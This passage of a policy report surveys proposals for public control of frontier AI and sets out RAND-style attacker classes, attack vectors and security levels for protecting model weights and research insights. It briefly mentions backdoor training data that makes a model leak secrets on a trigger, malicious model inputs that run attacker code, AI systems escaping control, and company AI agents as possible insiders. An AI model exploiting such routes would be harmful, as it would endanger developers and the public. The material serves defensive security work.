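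The Manhattan Project, which had about 130,000 people working on it at its peak, hid the bomb from the American public and its wartime enemies, but not from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed detailed designs to the Soviets, whose first bomb, in 1949, was close to a copy. The project is therefore weaker evidence than Hausenloy and colleagues suggest when they cite it as proof that a large organisation can keep a secret. If even one person in MAGIC's innermost compartments did what Fuchs did, a government could obtain the most advanced AI in the world.

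The ban on outside training would also get harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to look for ever smaller projects. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ calculations per training run and accepted that it would have to fall as methods improved. If methods kept improving at the pace Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report up to 2023, the limit would have had to fall about 23-fold between October 2023 and October 2026 to stop the same models.

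Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that membership raises another problem. The ban works better the more countries join, but each country will want its own scientists inside, and each of those scientists could leak information. They propose letting every state join the ban but admitting only a few carefully chosen people to the most advanced research. They argue that states would accept this in return for safety and a share of the profits. They expressly set aside the question of political feasibility, which includes whether the United States and China would accept it.

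### Several laboratories

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also wanted public control, but not by a single institution. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, a 2023 essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, he proposed a network of non-profit laboratories, independent of one another and overseen by several governments. They would study how to make AI safe and how to defend against AI systems that had escaped control or fallen into the wrong hands. Safety research could circulate widely, but some defensive methods would stay confidential so that attackers could not prepare for them.

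Bengio chose a network of laboratories to avoid a single point of failure. If one laboratory lost control of its AI, or a government seized it for its own purposes, the others could still respond. MAGIC has no such backup, though Hausenloy and colleagues mention a version with fewer than ten coordinated laboratories. They thought this version would encourage a wider range of research but somewhat weaken security and control.

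The arithmetic that Conjecture applied to people also applies to a network of laboratories. Suppose each laboratory has a 95% chance of keeping its weights safe for a given period, and that their failures are independent. With five laboratories, the chance that at least one loses its weights is about 23%, compared with 5% for a single laboratory. If all five hold models of similar ability, a thief needs to steal only one. The network therefore increases the risk of theft, though it reduces the risk that a keeper will misuse its power. Giving each laboratory a different part of the work could limit the risk of theft, but then the others could not fully replace one that failed.

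### A coalition that works through companies

Other proposals leave the weights with the companies. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), a Hoover Institution essay, argues that public bodies have no prospect of matching the money, staff and knowledge of private developers. It recommends a partnership between companies and a coalition of governments, with the British and American AI safety institutes, the civilian bodies that test new models, at its core.

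The coalition would assess what the most dangerous people and states could do with advanced AI, and guide the work on defences. Besides tests of commercial products, Zelikow and colleagues want some models trained specifically for their capacity to do terrible harm, much as vaccine scientists sometimes develop dangerous pathogens, so that governments can learn what an enemy might build and how to detect it. The coalition's staff would see company secrets and would have to protect them from competitors. Regulators would remain separate and national, and democratic governments would decide whether a risky product was worth its dangers.

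Membership would have three tiers. A small group of trusted allies would do the secret work. Members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, would not qualify automatically. The second tier would be the countries that make chips and supply computing power, possibly including China, and the third would be a wider scientific community. If companies were unwilling, the president could compel them to take part under the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government direct private industry for defence purposes. Zelikow and colleagues would prefer to make participation worthwhile, partly because skilled staff come from many countries and might not want to serve only one.

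This is a more practical starting point than MAGIC because the institutes and companies already exist. But the purpose-built models would be extremely dangerous secrets, and it is unclear who would hold them. Zelikow and colleagues mention American national laboratories and special company subsidiaries as places for sensitive work. They agree that this work would probably need SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, which companies can't reach without substantial government help. They expect controls to slow the spread of dangerous abilities but not prevent it.

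### Rival states watching one another

Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who co-wrote the essay, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* three months later with Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the company Scale AI. They opposed a national project like Aschenbrenner's. They thought China would notice it, fear that the United States was about to gain permanent dominance, and sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even attacks on data centres. They expected each great power to hold back if it knew others could sabotage its project, and called the situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

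States would still work together to keep weights and advanced chips away from terrorists and other rogue groups. The companies would hold the weights under stronger security and vet users who wanted the most dangerous abilities. Deterrence between great powers, however, requires each side to see roughly what its rival is building. A project nobody could spy on might provoke the attack the strategy is meant to prevent. Aschenbrenner wanted almost complete secrecy from China, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought some openness to inspection, or even to espionage, could make both sides safer.

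| Proposal | Who decides | Who holds the weights | Who gets access | Who oversees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's national project | The US president and national security agencies | A joint venture of the government, AI labs and cloud companies | The government first, then allies and civilian users | Congress and the courts |
| MAGIC, from Hausenloy and colleagues | The consortium, under a treaty | The consortium, at one site | Its own vetted scientists; members receive checked results | Member states |
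| Bengio's network | Independent non-profit laboratories, within agreed rules | Each laboratory | Laboratory staff; safety findings circulate more widely | Several governments together |
| Coalition, from Zelikow and colleagues | National governments, advised by the coalition's experts | Mostly the companies | Coalition evaluators, as well as the companies' customers | Elected governments and national regulators |
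| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's strategy | Each state for itself | The companies, with stronger security | Customers, with vetting for dangerous abilities | Each state at home, with rivals watching from abroad |

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more limited public role, in which a body would evaluate models but hold no secrets. Thieves would gain much less by breaking into it than into MAGIC, so it would need far less protection. But it could not guard the weights, which would be only as safe as the developers made them. It would also have to handle its test results carefully, since a public report of a dangerous ability could be an attention hazard.

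### How far the United States had moved

By December 2026 the US government was influencing which models companies released and who could use them, but it had not taken custody of their weights. Much of its influence came through requests. Semafor reported that the White House had asked the leading developers to submit their most powerful models for a cybersecurity assessment 30 days before release. The administration had discussed the rules with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish them, so outsiders could not judge the tests.

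In June 2026 President Trump told national security agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI from foreign theft, according to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports him. The partnerships are close to what Zelikow and colleagues had recommended, but they involve only the United States rather than a coalition. The same month the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, an order that EFF, a digital rights group, condemned.

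On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, will lead it. The other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* adds that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and that it was created after a voluntary accord under which AI companies would largely police themselves.

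The force is not a national AI project, despite its leader's background. It will not run a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, and its announced duties do not involve storing weights or classifying research. In a statement quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, Trump puts American leadership in AI first and the protection of the public second. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role, so its report is due around 1 February 2027.

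### Is state control inevitable?

In *Locked Down*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht thinks the government will go much further. He argues that modern states always bring powerful new weapons under their control and that AI has begun to look like one. He expects officials to ask companies whether thieves could break into their data centres or customers could get round the safeguards. The companies can honestly answer only that this is unlikely or would take time. Leicht doubts that this answer will satisfy any intelligence official or frightened politician.

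He also thinks the state can succeed. Early modern governments were too weak to stop the spread of the printing press, and in the 1990s the US government failed to contain encryption software, which anyone could copy. He argues that advanced AI is easier to control because it depends on huge data centres, scarce chips and investors who need the government's goodwill. A government that controlled the best models could also use them to detect and outpace everyone else's. He says the companies already cooperate, although no law requires it. Before Anthropic released its model Fable 5, it negotiated at length with the administration over the filters that block dangerous requests.

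The appointment of an intelligence chief to coordinate AI policy fits Leicht's prediction, but the voluntary accord is evidence against it. So is the administration's view, reported by Financial Express, that too much regulation would help China. A government that fears losing a race has reason to protect its companies' secrets but also to avoid slowing the companies down.

His claim that control could last is harder to accept. The US government has authority over American companies but not over the Chinese developers who are only months behind them, and chip controls can only partly slow those developers. A lockdown in one country would protect the newest abilities only for a while unless other governments joined it.

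Leicht fears that what he predicts will leave intelligence agencies or political appointees with control that nobody can take back. He wants security measures that divide authority, while there is still time, between civilian agencies and the intelligence services, between the legislature and the executive, and between outside organisations and the government. The Super Intelligence Force goes some way towards the first of these divisions by including the Federal Trade Commission, but its announced members are all federal officials, and none comes from Congress.

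## Protecting model weights from theft

Any company, government or international body that holds a model's weights has to stop others from copying them. How hard that is depends on the attacker, since precautions that defeat a hobbyist barely slow an intelligence service, and building defenses against one is slow and expensive. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which introduced the five security levels, therefore pairs each level with a class of attacker. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government security officials, security staff at AI companies and specialists in insider threats.

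### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and describes each by the largest operation that belongs to it.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Advantages at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist, or a skilled hacker trying targets at random | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools |
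| OC3 | Criminal syndicate, well-funded terrorist group or industrial spies; also insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure or, for an insider, legitimate access |
| OC4 | Leading intelligence agency on an ordinary operation | 100, with varied skills | A year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
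| OC5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Access and infrastructure developed over decades |

The classes describe operations, so one agency can appear in two of them. RAND estimates that the most capable states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. Insiders belong to OC3 even though they usually have little money or hacking skill, because stopping them costs a company about as much as stopping a criminal syndicate.

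### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

The same report lists 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. Fifteen are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting a flaw in outdated software, tricking an employee into giving up a password or finding a forgotten copy on a poorly protected machine. Seven need physical access, from planting a small device in an office to an armed break-in. Five work through people and include bribery, blackmail and getting an agent hired. Three go through suppliers. Three more reach data that has no normal connection to the outside, for instance by recording the radio signals that computers give off. The other five are specific to AI, such as sending the model an input that makes the computer running it execute the attacker's commands.

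RAND found real precedents for the vast majority of these methods. Attackers broke into LastPass, which stores people's passwords, by first exploiting a known flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. RAND also counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, based on press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

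For each vector, the experts estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. Success meant getting closer to the weights, though several barriers might remain. RAND reports that even an amateur had a 40–60% chance of exploiting software the company had failed to update. Bribery had at most a 20% chance of succeeding for a lone professional hacker, but 60–80% for a criminal syndicate and more than 80% for a top-priority state operation (OC5). Getting into a network with no outside connection was much harder. The experts gave an ordinary state operation a 20–40% chance and an OC5 operation 60–80%.

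These chances are for one attempt, and a company may face many. If ten independent attempts each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%, by the same arithmetic that Conjecture applied to leaks. The estimates are less certain for states than for criminals. The experts largely agreed about OC1 to OC3 but gave very different answers about OC4 and OC5, whose methods few of them would have seen. RAND thought its figures might well be too low, because most advanced operations go undiscovered for years and governments never reveal many of those they find.

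### Five levels of security

A system reaches a security level if it can probably withstand the matching class of attacker. RAND suggests measures for each level and expects a company at that level to keep all the measures from lower levels too.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures added | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multifactor login, commercial security products, basic staff training | None specified |
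| SL2 | Most opportunistic professionals (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, a record of every copy, outside security tests | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Restricted ways of using the weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme | Two |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading states (OC4) | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use | Four |
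| SL5 | Plausibly, most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, very strict limits on suppliers | Eight |

SL2 consists mostly of good ordinary practice, applied everywhere. It does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. From SL3 upwards, a company has to assume that an attacker will get past some of its defences, perhaps by using a software flaw that nobody else knows about. The higher levels therefore require independent layers of defence, so that an attacker who gets through one still has to get through the others.

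A company can't make up for a weakness in one area by spending more in another. Excellent software security won't protect the weights if a guard will take a $50,000 bribe to let a thief into the building. RAND left it to companies and governments to decide which level of protection a particular model needs.

### Keeping the weights in few places and few hands

The simplest defence is to keep fewer copies. Each backup, test machine and researcher's server that holds the weights gives a thief another target, and the weights are only as secure as the least protected copy. RAND's experts gave ordinary state operations a better than 80% chance of finding a less secure copy of sensitive data at an average company. At SL2, the company stores weights only on servers and monitors copies across its network. At SL3, it moves them to dedicated machines under central management. This removes forgotten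 copies, but a company with millions of customers still needs many copies because it has to run the model on many machines at once.

Encryption protects the copies that remain. Anyone who steals an encrypted disk needs the key to read it, so the company keeps its keys in a separate system. But the methods companies normally use to run a model don't work on encrypted weights. The computer has to decrypt the weights first, and then anyone who controls the computer may be able to read them.

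Confidential computing is meant to close that gap by making the chip protect the weights from the rest of the machine. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key that nobody can extract. When the chip starts, it uses this key to sign a record of the software it is running. The company checks the record, then sends the weights in a form that only an approved chip can decrypt. The chip blocks the rest of the machine from its memory, decrypts the weights, does the calculation and encrypts anything sensitive before sending it out. An intruder with full control of the machine's operating system would see only encrypted data.

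RAND's 2024 report found overwhelming agreement that this was an important next step, but the technology was not yet ready for large-scale use and was still incomplete two years later. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest security level, notes that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips relied on a protected area in the machine's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code. If an attacker broke into that processor, the chip's own protection could fail. Commercial suppliers also did not design their chips to resist physical attacks. None of the available products could stop a thief from combining several permitted operations to extract data that no single operation would reveal.

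Even perfect encryption would not protect the weights if hundreds of people could decrypt them, so at SL3 most employees work through a narrow software interface. They can question the model or run experiments on it but can't read the weights directly. This stops employees, and hackers who have stolen their passwords, from simply copying the file. RAND recommends keeping the interface small and using very little outside code, because every extra feature may contain a flaw. Researchers who study a model's inner workings are harder to restrict, since they need closer access to the weights. The interface also doesn't prevent a different kind of theft, in which someone collects the model's answers and uses them to imitate it.

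RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have direct access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the company cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. The more the interface limits what people can do with the weights, the less this disagreement matters, because someone who can use the weights but not copy them is much less dangerous.

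For the most sensitive actions, such as moving the weights or changing who can reach them, the company can require two people to approve. One way is to split a cryptographic key between them so that neither half works alone. This stops a single corrupt employee or a hacker who has taken over only one account. But it fails if the two people conspire, or if the second approves everything out of habit. The official American guidance that Thiergart and colleagues adopted suggests rotating the pairs to make conspiracy harder, though an attacker with enough time could still recruit or deceive both people.

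### Slowing the copy down

All these measures can fail without anyone noticing. A limit on outgoing data is designed for that case. It relies on the weights being large, since a thief inside the network still has to get the whole file out.

The time needed to copy a model's weights is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. A model with one trillion weights, each stored in eight bits, takes up 8 × 10¹² bits. At 1 gigabit a second, a common speed for an office network, copying the file takes about 2.2 hours, so a thief could finish overnight before anyone looked at the logs. At 1 megabit a second, it takes about 93 days, which would give the security team much longer to notice.

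The limit has to be built into the hardware, because a thief who controls the software could switch off a software limit. It also has to cover every way out of the protected area, because two connections at 1 megabit a second would halve the time a theft takes. Rounding each weight to half a byte would also halve the time, and might still leave a usable model. The company cannot rely on a speed limit alone, because a thief who hid the data in ordinary traffic at 1 megabit a second could take out nearly four terabytes in a year, enough for almost four copies of the model. Thiergart and colleagues therefore add a running count of how much data leaves, along with searches for information hidden in normal-looking traffic.

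RAND recorded a heated debate about these limits. Some experts thought they would prevent theft with few drawbacks, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. How well they work depends largely on how the company uses the model. One megabit a second carries roughly 20,000 words of plain text a second, enough for about 400 people to receive answers at 50 words a second each. That would suit a research team but not a public chatbot. The method also relies on the weights being much larger than everything the model legitimately sends out. Work that produces huge outputs would have to stay inside the protected area, or the company would need another defence.

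A slow connection doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive. The company also has to search people and equipment at the door and control any drives it uses for its own transfers.

### Checking hardware, suppliers and staff

Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who built a secret way into a chip during manufacture could bypass every other protection. They want companies to test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, to confirm that they isolate their memory and refuse unauthorised code. Inspectors would also X-ray critical parts and test them electrically, and suppliers would have to impose the same rules on their own subcontractors.

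Such checks are good at catching counterfeits and faults that affect a whole batch, but poor at catching a single altered part. If a spy tampered with one chip in a delivery of 10,000 and the company inspected 100 at random, it would have a 1% chance of picking that chip. Buying from several suppliers reduces the risk that one compromised product will undermine the whole system. The draft recommends this wherever possible, but some components have too few suppliers for it to work.

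The draft bases staff vetting on five levels of job sensitivity, from ordinary office work to direct custody of the weights. Everyone fills in a private version of the US government's security-clearance questionnaire, and for the two highest levels investigators also interview the candidate and people who know them. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. People at the middle level have to report foreign contacts, and custodians of the weights accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

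Vetting should keep out an applicant who has lied about their past, and may reveal debts or other pressures that a foreign agent could exploit. It works less well against someone who becomes disillusioned or open to bribery between checks. A foreign intelligence service could also prepare an agent with a convincing history, and the evidence against that person might exist only in classified files that private employers can't see. RAND's experts gave OC5 operations a better than 80% chance of placing an agent in an average company. A company's own AI agents now count as possible insiders too, since they can have legitimate access to its systems.

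### A checklist for SL3

RAND's 2024 report was a guide for security teams, explicitly not a standard for certifying companies. Two documents have since turned parts of it into detailed requirements.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) contains 262 security controls. RAND adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that many organisations with sensitive systems already use. The controls address 31 attack vectors that criminals or insiders could realistically use. RAND expects that a company could introduce them in stages over six to 12 months.

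The checklist should make claims about security easier to examine, because an auditor can check a specific control more easily than a promise to reduce insider risk. But the timetable is RAND's estimate, and even if it is right, a company has to start early. AISI and Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had recently trailed the best closed ones by about four to seven months. A company that began work on SL3 only after training an important model could still be installing controls when anyone could download a similar model.

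Existing rules for data centres leave gaps that such checklists could fill. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a think-tank study, found that current standards don't define model weights as critical data. It also found that the fast links between AI chips lack the points where security systems can inspect traffic on an ordinary network. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends introducing a standard in phases, starting with current best practice and working up to protection against the strongest states. Governments could then require a given level before buying services or approving exports.

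NIST has begun to work on the problem. It scheduled talks on the SL3 checklist and the SL5 draft for a workshop about AI data centres (NIST, 2026). *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft NIST publication from July, compares these data centres with scientific supercomputers to find threats that existing supercomputer guidance does not cover (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). NIST accepted comments on the draft until late September.

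### A first draft for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that brings together engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. In *Security*, a talk given that May, Thiergart (2025) described a group of about 40 people who wanted American AI companies to have the option of SL5 within three years. The technical side alone has since grown to about 100 people. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

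Version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is dated March and appeared as a paper in May. The web edition lists 43 controls in ten families. The standard covers only what a company has to plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and specialist staff, and it supplements NIST's catalogue of security controls.

The design depends on two boundaries, one inside the other. The outer boundary surrounds a network for developing and using the protected models. The network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network, though it can link several of the company's own sites. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

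This network contains "weight enclaves", the only places where computers can work directly with the protected weights. Each enclave has to be in a single building and have a hardware limit on the data that leaves it. Nothing runs in an enclave until the company has tested and signed it, so engineers can't write and try out code there. They do their everyday experiments in the larger network. To move a set of weights to another enclave, someone has to carry it on an encrypted drive.

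The buildings follow American rules for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken enclosure, normally without windows. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Wireless devices are banned. Only staff at the highest sensitivity level may enter without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. The computer racks in an enclave must weaken electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, so only one ten-billionth of the power escapes. Otherwise a spy with a sensitive receiver might learn about the calculations inside.

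Nobody could run a public chatbot this way, but Thiergart and colleagues had in mind a company close to automating its own AI research, which might earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it. Such a company could keep that model in the isolated network and sell access to weaker models run in ordinary data centres. The standard would be far less useful to a company whose most dangerous model was also its main product.

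Thiergart and colleagues list three main unsolved problems, including vetting and data screening. They doubt that private vetting is enough to stop the strongest states, and think companies may need government help, perhaps through classified contracts or a new law. They also don't know how to reliably detect malicious material in the huge amounts of outside data that models need. The draft requires companies to isolate and screen this data before it enters the network, but they admit that the best screening available is inadequate against a skilled attacker.

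The last problem is training a model across several sites. The computers normally exchange large amounts of data throughout training. If enclaves can exchange that much only on drives, such training may be impossible or may need very different methods. One idea, which the draft calls speculative, is for the sites to work separately and combine their results once a day. The restriction to drives might be unnecessary if companies could secure long-distance connections against the strongest states, but Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that anyone can.

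### Chips made to hold secrets

Encryption devices, fences and sealed rooms already exist, but no chip yet has all the protections that SL5 requires. Manufacturers take years to design a chip and must include its security features before production begins. Thiergart and colleagues therefore urge AI companies to negotiate with manufacturers early, but leave open whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

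Two approaches to protecting model weights seem promising. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, lets the AI chip protect its own memory without relying on the main processor for security, and checks that the chip carries out its tasks in the approved order. In the other approach, which works with existing chips, engineers combine many small operations into a few larger ones and verify that these cannot leak data, individually or together. Companies would not have to wait for new chips, but their software would be harder to build.

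A more ambitious idea, which RAND recommended developing in 2024, is a sealed device that would hold the weights and let users do only a limited set of things with them. Banks keep their cryptographic keys in similar devices, which use a key to sign or decrypt messages but never reveal it. A device for AI would be much harder to build because it would have to store a terabyte or more, far more than a cryptographic key takes up, and do enormous amounts of calculation without overheating or exposing its contents.

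Security specialists consider both kinds of hardware a high priority. For the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere ranked the areas where progress would matter most. Confidential computing came fourth and a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth. A national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first, which suggests that the participants did not expect technology alone to solve the problem.

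The six areas that the participants considered most cost-effective were cheaper kinds of work, such as a shared collection of security tools and better plans for responding to incidents, and included neither kind of hardware. Several of the people who wrote the agenda work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from some of the recommendations, including those on security testing, auditing, standards and public-private partnerships to invest in AI security. It doesn't list hardware for protecting weights among them, though such partnerships could help pay for that hardware.

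Demand from AI companies may not be enough to get the hardware built. IAPS says technologies for defending against the strongest states are still underfunded, including ways to stop chips from leaking information through their power use or emissions. It wants governments to pay for some of this research. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* goes further and proposes a national effort to reach the highest security level.

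### Can any of this stop a determined state?

Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Even American intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches, which gives some reason for this pessimism. RAND's 2024 report said that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". Models that serve customers run on internet-connected systems, and the report said that standard methods and ready-made products could not protect such systems from a capable and determined state.

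The objection is stronger when the model is valuable. A state can carry out only a handful of top-priority operations, but stealing the weights of the world's most capable model would be an obvious choice for one of them. The theft might also cost a state much less than the $1 billion in the definition of OC5, because states already develop hacking tools and networks of agents for many other purposes.

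RAND has since become more hopeful about sites built only to run finished models. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that companies or governments could build such sites to SL5 now with proven technology. The sites would be divided into strictly separated parts and use data diodes, devices that let information travel in only one direction. RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response, where users can accept much less convenience than chatbot customers. The proposal weakens the claim that nothing can be done, but it does not show how a company could train its models or serve the public at the same level of security. It is also still a design, and no state is known to have tested its defences.

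For systems in everyday use, security doesn't have to be perfect to be worthwhile, because most attackers are not OC5. A company that reached SL3 could probably keep its weights from criminals, terrorist groups and disgruntled staff. At SL4 it could stop most attacks of the kind that leading states carry out more than 100 times a year, and a state that still wanted the weights would have to use one of its few top-priority operations to get them. That would protect many valuable models that are not the best in the world.

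RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would slow research or hinder collaboration. A company that falls behind its rivals because of its security may end up protecting a model that is no longer worth stealing. Companies could reduce this burden by applying the strictest rules only to their most dangerous models, as the SL5 draft does.

None of the levels offers much protection against the government of the country where the weights are. RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state working in secret, and warns that companies will have a much harder time protecting weights in countries whose intelligence services operate against targets at home. A government can also order a company to hand over the weights, or send soldiers to take them. Moving the weights from a company to a national project would not reduce this risk.

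Defences that a foreign state eventually breaks can still gain time. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind the best closed models, a thief delayed by six months might get little more than it could have downloaded for free. During the delay, defenders could use the model to find and repair weaknesses. But a spy who stayed inside the company's network could start copying each new model as soon as it was trained, so the company would gain much less time unless it discovered the intrusion.

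## Protecting research ideas

A company can keep its model weights on a few guarded servers and limit how fast data leaves them. These measures do little to protect an algorithmic insight, because researchers write it into code, discuss it in chat channels, draw it on whiteboards and remember it when they change jobs. A connection slow enough to delay the theft of a terabyte for months would still transmit a page of text in a fraction of a second.

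The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. If they were right, one person working alone was able to reach the company's research discussions. Aschenbrenner, who later predicted a national AI project, wrote to the board while he worked at OpenAI that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China and other adversaries. OpenAI disputed his description of its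 security.

### What a stolen insight is worth

At the eight-month halving time that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, a developer who has *m* months of progress that a rival lacks can match the rival's model with less computation, by a factor of

2^(*m*/8)

For 18 months the factor is 2^2.25, or about 4.8, so a thief who stole 18 months of insights could train an equally good model with roughly a fifth of the computation. This gain is nearly as large as the one leading developers were making each year by adding computation.

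This calculation assumes that the thief starts with none of the insights, steals all of them and can use them immediately. It also treats the whole field's progress as if one company had kept it secret. If the insights behind half of the halvings were already public, the secret ones would be worth only a factor of 2.2.

The rate is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), the source of the rate, puts the halving time between five and 14 months, so 18 months of insights could be worth from 2.4 to 12 times the computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the gain up to 2023 to the switch from an older design to the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. Google published the transformer in 2017, so the average rate may overstate what today's secrets are worth, especially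 to a thief with few chips, though such a thief could still sell them to someone with more.

### Forty-four routes to an idea

For their RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists in May 2025. Ten met in San Francisco for two days and ten answered in writing, and the researchers also held eight interviews. The specialists judged which of RAND's five classes of attacker could use each route to an insight, and how well defences would work against it. The researchers compared the strength of the attacks with that of the defences to produce a "gap score", which they used to find where their draft security levels were too weak or stricter than necessary.

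The group included four security engineers, four security leaders and three experts on human spying, but only one specialist in AI research and one in AI safety. Its judgements about how thieves work therefore deserve more weight than its judgements about how security would affect research.

The study lists 44 attack vectors, 38 of which also threaten model weights. The other six matter mainly because people can pass on an idea by talking about it or showing it. They are former employees, conversations designed to draw out secrets, surveillance from outside a building, listening devices hidden inside it, glances over someone's shoulder, and training data that teaches a model to copy secrets out when it meets a trigger. In experiments at 46 companies in 2016, testers looking over people's shoulders saw sensitive information in 91% of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15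 minutes.

The biggest gaps were in people's behaviour. The specialists thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, tampered-with open-source software and talkative former employees. They were most worried about human spying and careless conversation. AI researchers like to discuss their work and may not know which details are secret, so a friendly stranger at a conference dinner can learn a lot from them.

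AI coding assistants can also leak secrets. One that can read a company's entire codebase may suggest secret code to an employee who has no permission to see it. In 2025, outside researchers found a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat assistant that let attackers extract source code from private projects.

### Five levels for insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker as the security levels for model weights. They illustrate the levels with an imaginary company that has found a cheaper recipe for training models. A researcher on another team that chooses the training data needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on that data. With no precautions, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop.

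| Level | Examples of measures added | How the researcher gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intruders; confidentiality agreements that mention insights | She reads the full recipe in the company's internal files |
| ISL2 | Sharing only with teams that need to know; security training; exit procedures | Her manager asks the recipe's team leader, who sends a summary |
| ISL3 | Compartments with codewords; background checks; no personal devices; monitoring for unusual behaviour | A cleared colleague writes a summary without the techniques, and the system logs the transfer |
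| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; travel approval; searches at the exit | Two people approve the summary, which carries a mark that identifies the recipient |
| ISL5 | Separate sealed buildings; no remote work; government-style clearances | She applies through an administrator, and staff carry the summary over on a drive |

From ISL2 upwards, a researcher who asks another team a question gets an answer but not the recipe, so a thief who takes over her account can't get the recipe either. At ISL2 this depends on managers' judgment. At ISL3 computer systems enforce the restriction, and a spy who asks several teams for material may set off an alarm. At ISL4 a hacker with complete control of her team's servers still can't read the other team's files.

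The security levels for insights are in addition to security for the weights, because stolen weights can also reveal techniques. A company may still choose different levels for the two. If it thought thieves were more likely to want the weights, for example, it could protect them against ordinary state operations and its insights only against opportunistic hackers.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive" and warn against using it as a compliance checklist. It estimates what a company would need to protect a given insight from a given class of attacker. It does not settle which insights deserve protection, so a government that wanted to require ISL3 would have to decide which ones the rule covered.

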